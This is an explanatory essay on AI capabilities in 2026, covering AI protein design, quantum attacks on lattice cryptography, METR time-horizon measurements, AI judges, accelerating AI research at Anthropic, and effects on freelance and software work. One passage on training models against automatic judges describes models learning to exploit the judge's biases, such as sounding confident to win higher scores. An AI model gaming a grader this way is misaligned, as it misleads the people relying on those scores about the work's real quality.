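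GPT-6.2 did more of the work in a second experiment, in which it wrote new amino-acid sequences for proteins whose structures were already known. 85% of the new versions designed for the target MDM2 attached to it, as did 62% of those for VEGF-A. The typical VEGF-A design differed from its original in half of its sequence, so the model wasn't just copying. But the task was much easier than inventing a protein, because the model started from ones that already worked.

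On other tasks, OpenAI's models beat specialized tools on some tests and did worse on others. In a computer test of designing a protein around a required feature, 43.7% of the designs by OpenAI's newest internal model met the standard, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion on that test, but it outscored a specialized program, 93% to 50%, at predicting how small molecules fit into proteins. Faisal notes that some of these scores may reflect memorized structures. At predicting a protein's complete structure from its sequence, OpenAI's best internal model scored 0.38 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while ESMFold2 scored 0.93.

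Specialized models have also improved. In October, UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (2026) announced RFdiffusion3, an open-source model that places individual atoms, whereas earlier methods mostly arranged amino acids. This precision matters for enzymes, proteins that speed up chemical reactions, because an enzyme may fail if a few atoms are slightly out of place. 张 (2026), in *生成式AI能从原子层面设计蛋白质*, reports that RFdiffusion3 outperformed its predecessor on 37 of 41 known enzyme sites in computer tests. In the laboratory, one enzyme designed with the model broke down the toxic compound paraoxon, and another cut a protein fragment linked to disease.

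The 35 proteins are new, but other AI systems could already design proteins like them. GPT-6.2 mostly adds convenience. A biologist can tell it in ordinary language where a protein should attach and how many coils it should have, and doesn't need a separate program for each step.

After that, laboratory testing still limits the pace. TTT-Discover makes 25,600 attempts at a single problem, while this experiment tested 322 designs across five targets. Binding is also only the first requirement for a useful protein. OpenAI published no measurements of how tightly the proteins bind, whether they do anything useful once bound, or whether they are toxic. A medicine would need all of these measurements, followed by trials in people. A better design model can shorten those stages only by reducing the number of bad candidates that enter them.

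### A weakness in some lattice problems

In the same month, Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to withstand quantum computers. These results are mathematical, but they concern technology that people already use. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, notes that most web servers and browsers support ML-KEM, a US standard based on lattices.

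Lattice cryptography hides a secret list of numbers by publishing many weighted sums of them, such as 3a + 5b + 2c, keeping only the remainder after dividing each sum by some fixed number. Anyone with enough exact sums could recover a, b and c by ordinary algebra, so the method adds a small random error to each sum. Finding the secret then amounts to finding the nearest point in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions, and nobody knows a fast way to do that.

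The standards use structured lattices, whose numbers follow a pattern, because the pattern makes encryption more efficient. Cryptographers have long wondered whether it also helps an attacker. The best practical attacks make essentially no use of it.

Anthropic's main result is a quantum algorithm that exploits the pattern. A structured lattice consists of blocks. If the number of blocks stays fixed, the algorithm's running time grows like n^(c log n), where n is the block size and c is a constant. This is much slower than exponential growth. For example, when n doubles from 256 to 512, a method that takes 2ⁿ steps goes from 2²⁵⁶ steps to 2⁵¹², while a method that takes n^(log₂ n) steps goes from 2⁶⁴ to only 2⁸¹.

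These numbers illustrate the growth, not the amount of computing the attack would actually need. On November 16, two weeks before publication, Anthropic shared drafts with independent cryptographers, several of whom belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of the standards this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. Previously known attacks need vastly less computing and are still far out of reach.

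The attack does badly in practice because the new algorithm scales well with the size of the blocks but badly with their number. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two standards that CIRG assessed, keep each block at size 256 and add blocks to increase security. Scott Aaronson, quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026), thinks the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether someone can fix the poor scaling with the number of blocks. CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon but doesn't know whether they will make real systems easier to break.

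CIRG recommends that organizations keep moving to the new standards, because waiting would leave them with older codes that a quantum computer could break with far fewer operations. It also suggests choosing the highest security level each application can support and designing systems so that one code can quickly replace another. Constantin (2026) reports in *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’* that Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT agreed that the work doesn't threaten today's encryption.

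This is a better example of something that no person or existing tool had done than the protein designs are. Aaronson says the growth with block size is much better than anyone previously knew how to achieve or expected. Existing attacks still work better on the codes in use, though. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that unreleased Claude models produced the research in a test of what Anthropic's systems can do.

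There were other results of this kind in 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use. CIRG also mentions slightly faster attacks on structured lattices. These run on ordinary computers and build on an OpenAI result in complexity theory.

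Anthropic's failed attempts may be as useful as its main result. It found no better attack on unstructured lattices, which have no pattern to exploit, and no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. Its three other papers strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices. CIRG considers all this meaningful evidence that those systems are secure. A failed attack is stronger evidence if the attacker tried harder, so CIRG asks AI companies to publish what they attempted, which systems they failed to break and how much effort they put into each.

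Claude's result did not require a laboratory experiment, because other people can check an algorithm on paper. Nobody can run the attack yet, because no quantum computer is anywhere near large enough, and nobody will ever build one that is unless the attack can be made to need fewer resources.

### Research-level physics

Theoretical physicists also work largely on paper, so AI might be expected to make progress in their field after mathematics. One test is CritPt, a benchmark that physicists built in 2025 from unpublished research-style problems. When it came out that fall, GPT-5 solved only about one in 20 of the full problems without tools, and about one in ten when it could run code. Those scores are more than a year old and predate GPT-6 and Claude Fable, so they are a baseline, not a measure of current models. Because the physicists who wrote the problems already knew the answers, even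 a perfect score would show only that a model can do research-level calculations, not that it can make discoveries.

The eight physics problems that one OpenProblemBench judge thought GPT-6 Astra had solved come closer, because nobody knew the answers. But where a problem only extends a recent paper, the physicists who wrote that paper could often have worked out the answer if they had spent the time. A correct answer to such a problem would still be new, but only weak evidence that the AI can do something physicists can't.

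A calculation can settle all of these questions, but no benchmark of written answers tests whether a theory describes nature. If a model proposed a new particle, physicists would still need a detector and perhaps years of data to find out whether it exists.

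## How does AI do on problems whose answers cannot be checked automatically?

An open-ended problem, unlike an open problem such as one of Erdős's, has no fixed right answer, so people have to judge the quality of the work. Examples include deciding what a laboratory should study next and writing a short story.

A model can be excellent at open problems and still do badly at open-ended ones, because open-ended work requires extra decisions. Suppose a company asks a researcher why customers trust its chatbot less than they did last year. The researcher first has to narrow the question, perhaps to whether people now ignore advice they used to follow. If the first results are ambiguous, the researcher has to decide whether they are meaningful or due to chance. The researcher also has to decide when the evidence is good enough to stop. A model proving a theorem in Lean may also have to judge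 which approaches look promising, but a person has already chosen the question, and the model is finished when Lean accepts the proof.

Open-ended work is also hard to grade because graders disagree. The AI judges in OpenProblemBench disagreed even about proofs, which are either right or wrong. Suppose readers' scores for the same essay typically differ from the average by two points on a ten-point scale. The average of three readers will then typically be off by about 1.2 points (2/√3), which is too much to distinguish two essays whose true scores are one point apart. A hundred readers would reduce the error to 0.2 points, but few researchers can pay a hundred experts to read everything a model writes.

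### Measuring work by how long it takes people

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how much work an AI agent can do by itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.
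2. The AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people need.
4. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon.

The curve is p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ), where t is the time people need for a task, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is eight hours and b is 1, the agent has at least an 80% chance of success only on tasks of two hours or less, so the horizon can change a lot with the success rate required.

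An eight-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on tasks they can do. An agent with this horizon can't necessarily replace an employee for a day, because the people METR times are more like new hires, who know nothing about the project beforehand. METR also designed the original tasks to be self-contained, with clear goals that a program can score, so they contain very little open-ended work.

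METR found that AI agents' performance dropped substantially when it scored their work as a whole instead of by algorithm. In a March 2026 entry in its *Notes*, METR reported a similar result for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed the automatic tests.

### The November update

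By early 2026 the best models were becoming too capable for METR's tasks to measure reliably. In January, METR (2026) increased from 14 to 31 the number of tasks that would take a person at least eight hours, but in May it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a larger update that METR published on November 20, evaluated public models on abilities that matter for AI research and development (R&D). It added tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article.

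Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

The growth rate of time horizons is probably more reliable than the 40-hour figure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If the human times were all too long or all too short by about as much as people differ from each other, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time would stay the same, because every model's horizon would be multiplied by the same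 number. The doubling time could change, though, if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

Equal growth in the horizon can also reflect different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. For AI, tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard as tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

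### Two tests of judgment

The update also included two tasks in which success depends on judgment. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers scored the designs and did not consider any of them useful.

Designing an evaluation is open-ended work. The designer has to find something worth measuring and foresee how a model could score well without having the ability being tested. METR's staff design evaluations professionally, so they are well placed to judge the results. But they all work for one organization, and a design that doesn't suit METR might be useful elsewhere. A score of zero would also mean less if most human designs failed, and researchers do discard many of their own ideas.

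Models have improved at this task. METR rated the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar," while models a year ago were "clearly below the bar." Faisal, however, writes that no model cleared the bar, perhaps because the two accounts treat a borderline result differently. METR's researchers might not use a design even if it is near the bar.

In the other task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This task needs no original ideas, so it tests judgment more directly than designing an evaluation does. But the standard for a good rating has to come from people, so a model that noticed a flaw all the experts had missed would lose points for it. This is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall, but it would matter more as models improved.

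Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who has long argued that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in practice, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

Earlier experiments had already shown that judging an idea before anyone has tried it can be misleading. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers in language processing to write one research proposal each. They generated competing proposals with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and put both sets into the same style. Then 79 researchers reviewed the proposals without knowing which ones the AI had written. On a ten-point scale, the AI's proposals averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ones 4.84. The reviewers rated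 the AI's proposals as slightly less feasible.

A proposal can seem new partly because nobody has yet found its flaws, so this may be weaker evidence than it seemed that a language model could already do one of the most creative parts of research better than experts.

In a second experiment, reported in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), the team randomly assigned proposals from people or AI to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a project and wrote a short paper about it. New reviewers then scored the papers, again without knowing where the ideas had come from. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality, and the human ideas ended up scoring higher on many measures.

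The experiment gives good evidence that ratings of the AI's ideas fell further once the projects were carried out. It gives weaker evidence about which ideas were better in the end, because 43 projects are too few to show a small difference in quality. Researchers were assigned ideas at random, so the AI's ideas are unlikely to have gone to weaker researchers. The experiment also shows that rating proposals without carrying them out can mislead, and thousands more such ratings would not have corrected the error.

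Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now more than two years old, so these results are weak evidence about current models. In 2026 researchers could give an agent the whole project instead. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes CRUX, a series of evaluations on long, messy tasks. One tested whether agents built on leading models could do open-ended AI research and write it up. Expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the agents' papers.

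The agents did everything, so a rejection could come from a poor idea, badly run experiments or a misreading of the results. The CRUX papers predate the release of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with better models.

These rejections came in the same year that AI produced hundreds of new mathematical proofs. Writing a paper can't have been the obstacle in itself, even if many of the mathematical papers were badly written. OpenAI chose each mathematical problem in advance, and a proof of the right statement counted however clumsy it was. In AI research, by contrast, an experiment can run correctly and still not be worth doing.

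### Many answers with little variety

People judging open-ended work often want work that differs from everyone else's. Language models are poor at producing it, at least when asked in the ordinary way. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 real requests with no single right answer and compared what different models wrote. Each model tended to repeat itself, and models from different companies gave similar answers. When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, nearly all the answers described time as a river or a weaver.

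This is probably partly because models tend to produce whatever is most common in their sources. That helps with questions of fact, but the most common metaphor is a cliché. Training on human ratings may make this worse if raters tend to like the same safe answers.

Repetition also limits what AI can gain by generating thousands of ideas and keeping the best. In their first experiment, Si and his co-authors generated 4,000 rough ideas on each topic and found that only about 200 were distinct, so generating more would mostly produce repeats. If one distinct idea in a thousand were excellent, 4,000 independent attempts would have a 98% chance of including an excellent one, but 200 would have only an 18% chance.

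These results are for older models, and researchers have ways to get more variety. AlphaEvolve, for example, deliberately keeps programs that differ from the current best. This is practical because its evaluator later tests whether an unusual program works. Metaphors can't be checked this way, so an editor with 4,000 unusual ones would still have to read them.

### AI research as a test case

AI research combines checkable work, such as making a training program run faster, with open-ended work, such as choosing which of a hundred possible experiments deserves a month of computing. If AI can do both, it can help build its successors, which can then help more with building theirs, a process called recursive self-improvement.

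AI clearly helps with the part of research that can be checked automatically. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a training script. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, which made them about 1.8 times as fast. But everyone had the same task and the same measure of success, so the study doesn't show whether Fable 5 would help people choose a better task.

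The most important evidence on AI research as a whole comes from inside the companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 5, 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

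Outsiders cannot easily evaluate this estimate. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it.

People also disagree about whether the estimate meets a threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy. The threshold is progress at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it. Earlier that week, Anthropic had written in its S-1 securities filing only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said that it had met the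 threshold, but based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to an October report covered in Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI was writing most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Capability had risen at a steady rate on the company's internal measure. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

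The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) then reported an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, published on November 29, in which he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The situation may have changed in the weeks since the earlier report, or he may have been using the term more broadly, since AI can help build a model without measurably speeding up progress. An interview remark is weaker evidence than a measured trend, but the trend also came from the company.

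### How much open-ended skill does a doubling require?

METR's estimate for Anthropic uses well-specified tasks to measure progress. That progress came from research, which includes open-ended decisions, but the progress alone does not show that AI is now making any of those decisions well.

If half of research time goes on work that can be checked automatically, AI could double the speed of research without contributing anything to the open-ended half. Suppose a share s of research time goes on checkable work, people do the rest at their usual speed, and the two have to happen one after the other. If AI made the checkable work instantaneous, the whole process would speed up by a factor of 1/(1 − s), which is 2 when s is one half.

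A larger speed-up would be harder to explain this way. For research to go ten times as fast, AI would have to take over the work that now fills nine-tenths of the time, including many of the decisions people make. These numbers are only a rough guide, because real laboratories do several things at once and AI doesn't finish any work instantly. Still, a larger speed-up would probably be better evidence about AI's judgment.

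Computing power could also become a limit. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides self-improvement into three steps: better models supply more research labor, more labor adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thinks the Anthropic findings are strong evidence for the first step. On the second step, they count against the view that a shortage of computing power would prevent even a doubling, but he still finds it plausible that a shortage will matter later.

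Such a shortage would make judgment more valuable. TTT-Discover can make thousands of failed attempts because each one costs little. If an experiment requires a large training run, a company can afford only a few such experiments, and someone has to choose which to run.

### Does skill carry over?

Kapoor and colleagues see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously. But they object that most tests of progress toward it use tasks that are easy to check, where models have improved fastest, partly because companies can train on such tasks with verifiable rewards.

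The opposing view is that reasoning is general enough that training on checkable tasks also improves everything else, perhaps after a delay. Forecasts of very rapid progress depend on something like this. Cotra points out that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. Getting there would require systems that are good at deciding what to work on as well as at optimizing code.

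Some evidence suggests that progress on problems with automatically checkable answers carries over to other problems. METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons in several fields outside its main set of tasks, although the horizons differed greatly in length. Models also improved at designing evaluations, even though they had no automatic way to check whether a design was good.

Data from the companies' daily work suggests the opposite. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to verify. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared this and similar data from Google with time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

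These ratios are large, but they don't show whether the gap is lasting or only a delay. If horizons on both kinds of work double every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so AI would reach a given horizon on real work about 18 months after reaching it on the benchmarks. We should also expect some gap because real jobs involve prior knowledge, unclear goals and other people, which METR's tasks leave out.

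Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. He reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. If so, progress on real work isn't just delayed, and Kapoor and colleagues are right. Four months is a short period, though, and employees may have given the models harder work as the models improved and they trusted them more, which would lower the success rate. Part of the growing gap could also come from the extrapolations being too steep.

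### Could AI judges supply the missing check?

Even if skill doesn't carry over by itself, companies could train models on open-ended work by having another model grade it. The grader might use a checklist (for example, whether an essay answers the most likely objection) or choose the better of two drafts. If its grades were good enough, the grader could do for open-ended work what Lean does for proofs.

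How accurate an AI judge needs to be depends on how rare good work is. Suppose one research idea in 100 is worth pursuing, and the judge accepts 80% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones. Out of 10,000 ideas, it accepts 80 good ones and 1,980 bad ones, so only 4% of the accepted ideas are good. Generating more ideas doesn't change that percentage. If the judge accepted only 1% of the bad ideas, 45% of the accepted ones would be good, and a person could read them all. A judge can look fairly accurate on an ordinary test, where half of the examples are good, and still be nearly useless for finding good ideas when they are rare.

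Training a model against an automatic judge is riskier than using the judge as a filter, because training rewards whatever the judge accepts. If the judge gives higher scores to confident conclusions, the model will learn to sound confident. Human raters have this weakness too, but a model can make millions of attempts to score well with an automatic judge and is likely to find more of its mistakes.

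The available evidence doesn't suggest that AI judges are ready. Models did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments, which is the kind of judging this plan needs. Jiang, Chai and colleagues had 25 people rate each of many open-ended answers, and found that automatic judges matched human ratings less well when the people disagreed. Such answers may have no single correct grade, so a more capable judge would not necessarily do better.

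People are imperfect judges too, but human research still makes progress. Reviewers reject good papers and accept bad ones, but over the years other researchers try to use the results and find out which hold up. An AI judge could learn from these later outcomes instead of first impressions. Si and his co-authors' second experiment shows why that would help and why it would be slow. Experts spent more than 4,000 hours finding out how 43 ideas turned out.

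The data so far show a gap between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended work, but not how fast that gap is changing. Time horizons are measured in numbers, while METR rates evaluation design on a scale with only a few verbal grades. Moving from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" in a year is real progress, but nobody knows how it compares with a tenfold increase in the length of tasks that a program can check.

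## How much value comes from new capability rather than from automation?

In his essay on knowledge-creating models, Cunningham also sketches who profits when AI spreads a known method and who profits when it finds a better one. His model economy has L people, each with one unit of labor, and makes a single good. Everybody knows some recipes for the good. The best producer's recipe takes c₁ units of labor to make one unit of the good, and the next-best producer's takes c₂.

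The best producer hires everybody else. A worker could earn 1/c₂ units of the good from the next-best producer, so the best producer has to pay that much and keeps the rest:

output = L / c₁

profit = (1/c₁ − 1/c₂) × (L − 1)

Suppose there are 100 people, the best recipe costs 1, and the next-best costs 2. Together the people make 100 units. Each of the 99 workers gets half a unit, and the producer earns a profit of 49.5. The table shows what happens when the recipes change. The "newcomer" is one of the 99 workers.

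| | c₁ | c₂ | Output | Profit | Pay per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 2 | 100 | 49.5 | 0.5 |
| Everybody learns the best recipe | 1 | 1 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| A newcomer finds a recipe costing 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 200 | 99 | 1 |
| The best producer finds a recipe costing 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 200 | 148.5 | 0.5 |
| A newcomer finds a recipe costing 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 111 | 11 | 1 |

Sharing the best recipe leaves output at 100 and shifts all the profit to the workers. A newcomer's recipe at half the cost doubles output and earns the newcomer a profit of 99. The workers' pay also doubles, because the previous best producer could now hire them instead. But if the best producer makes the same discovery, the workers gain nothing, because their best alternative is no better than before.

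A company whose model finds a valuable recipe has a reason to keep it exclusive, because profit depends on how much better the best recipe is than the next-best. Cunningham expects AI companies to use such discoveries themselves or license them to partners. He also expects a rush for patents, some of them wasteful because somebody else would have made the discovery anyway. OpenAI gave away its October proofs, but that is weak evidence against him, since nobody can patent a theorem. Anthropic has more to lose from sharing its methods for AI research, and it withheld most of METR's best evidence about them.

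### What the model leaves out

Cunningham calls the sketch "a promissory note" for a fuller model. The sketch's most important assumption is that the best producer can apply a recipe to everybody's labor. That is reasonable for a factory process, but much of what people learn from a chatbot helps only with their own work, as Cunningham points out. Suppose instead that nobody can hire anybody, and that the best recipe takes one unit of labor per unit of output while the other 99 people's recipes take two. The best producer makes one unit and the others make half a unit each, so total output is 50.5. Once everybody knows the best recipe, it is 100. Sharing old knowledge can nearly double output in this case, though it adds nothing in the original model.

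The model also leaves out machines that do the work. If AI agents supplied as much labor as another 100 people, using the old recipe, output would rise from 100 to 200. A discovery that halves the labor needed per unit would have the same effect. We therefore can't tell from total output alone how much of AI's value comes from new knowledge and how much from extra labor.

The model has only one good, so it can't include the new goods that Brynjolfsson thought mattered most in the long run. It also assumes that people want everything the economy can make, which is a poor assumption for software.

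### The falling premium on expertise

Cunningham predicts that knowledge-sharing models will reduce "knowledge rents," the extra money that people and firms earn from knowing what others don't. He thinks the models could also weaken the incentive to find things out, because competitors would learn about a discovery sooner.

SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, who followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. In the kinds of work most exposed to language models, demand fell by about 7% after ChatGPT came out. The combined power of a freelancer's education, job history, ratings and profile to predict who got hired also fell, by about 7.8%, while the hourly rate became a better predictor.

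This fits Cunningham's prediction, but clients may care about skill as much as before and have stopped trusting profiles because a chatbot can write anybody a polished one.

The cheapest work seems to have declined most. According to *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, Upwork's managers said in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less. In the first half of the year, the number of entry-level projects fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the whole market.

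There were 90% more generative AI contracts in the first quarter than a year earlier, but average income per contract fell by 13%. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. Both findings can be true if these projects pay better than other work but less than they used to.

### How much paid work can AI do?

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark takes its tasks from professionals in 44 occupations who have 14 years of experience on average (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). One task is to draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band, showing every microphone, amplifier and loudspeaker. Experts compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which.

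Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that the best model in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or outperformed the professional 47.6% of the time. In updated results, the top model reached roughly 74%.

It is hard to say how the models of late 2026 compare with professionals. OpenAI gave no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October article in EconoTimes (2026). Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* covers recent models but compares them only with each other, so its ratings don't show how often a model would beat a professional. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with a rating of 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856, while Claude Fable 5.2 has 1830. With margins of error of about 26 points, these four are close to a tie. Under the usual rating formula, Opus 5.5 should win about 82% of comparisons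 with the reference model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which has a rating of 1600.

Scores are much lower on the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). Its 240 projects come from experienced Upwork freelancers and include animations, floor plans and jewelry designs. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and about $633, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

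The best agent passed this test on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of the increase may come from a better setup, which included a second agent that criticized the first one's work. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $30 for the agents tested at launch. These results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the best current score is probably higher.

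One project asked for a new bathroom design. GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed. A client would have to open the 3D file to notice. The Center for AI Safety's automatic judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, nearly three times the score people gave it, partly because the judge was also bad at operating professional software.

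Clients would also have to pay for failed attempts, so a success rate of 15.8% does not mean they could save 15.8% of the freelance bill. If Fable 5 used its full $150 budget every time, each acceptable result would cost about $950 ($150 / 0.158), more than the average freelancer's price, and somebody would still have to find the good results among the bad ones. Most attempts probably cost less than the limit, and AI prices fall quickly.

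Even much higher scores on either benchmark would not mean that AI could take over whole jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. For instance, the Remote Labor Index leaves out any project that requires talking to the client, which is a large part of many freelancers' work.

A benchmark that covers the whole economy may also miss the largest gains. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where the most capable models earn a high return, such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading. If they are right, an AI could be worth a great deal even if it did nothing for most occupations. In November, the best model scored only 12% on their test of such fields.

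### More code, but not much more software

Programming is the best-studied case of AI speeding up one part of a job. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with records of which AI tools they used, and compared developers who adopted a tool with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with agents that work alongside the programmer and 180% with agents that work on their own.

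The gains shrank at each later stage. Developers who used AI started 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps in four app marketplaces rose moderately, but overall app use did not rise.

They explain this by human bottlenecks. Somebody still has to review the code, test it and decide what to build, and more AI coding is a poor substitute for that work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, where zero would mean that neither could replace the other at all. In a standard formula with this elasticity and equal weights,

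output = (½ × a⁻³ + ½ × h⁻³)^(−1/3),

where a is the amount of AI-assisted coding and h the amount of human work, each compared with its level before AI. If coding rises by 180% (a = 2.8) and human work stays the same (h = 1), output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited coding would raise it by only 26%.

The equal weights are only an illustration, but the result is close to the 30% the study found. The result also suggests that a faster coding agent would now add very little unless it could also do some of the reviewing and deciding. The data predate the models of late 2026, which can do more of that work.

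App use has not risen, so even the 30% may overstate what users gained, because a release that nobody uses takes time to make without helping anyone. However, app marketplaces don't cover programs that people write for themselves or for one company, and AI has made those much easier to produce.

### Are these "simple tasks"?

The work that AI automates is no longer simple, if "simple" means short or easy for a beginner. GDPval's tasks come from people with long careers, and half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index took a professional more than 11 hours. Few of these tasks and projects are routine in the economists' sense either, which means that they follow rules someone could write down. Nobody could write down the rules for designing an advertisement, for example.

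The length of a task isn't a good guide to whether AI can do it. In the Remote Labor Index, AI was no less successful on projects that took people longer, so the Center for AI Safety did not calculate time horizons. Models couldn't transcribe a piece of music or test a real-time game, tasks a skilled person can do quickly. Some digital art and programming that would have taken a person hours took them minutes.

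"Self-contained" would describe this work better than "simple", because the client can write down everything the worker needs. "Simple" is more accurate for the Upwork market, where entry-level projects have fallen faster than the rest. A client who stops posting a $100 translation job has usually found a way to do it without a freelancer, but a benchmark score shows only that a model could do the work.

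### Work that people knew how to do but rarely bought

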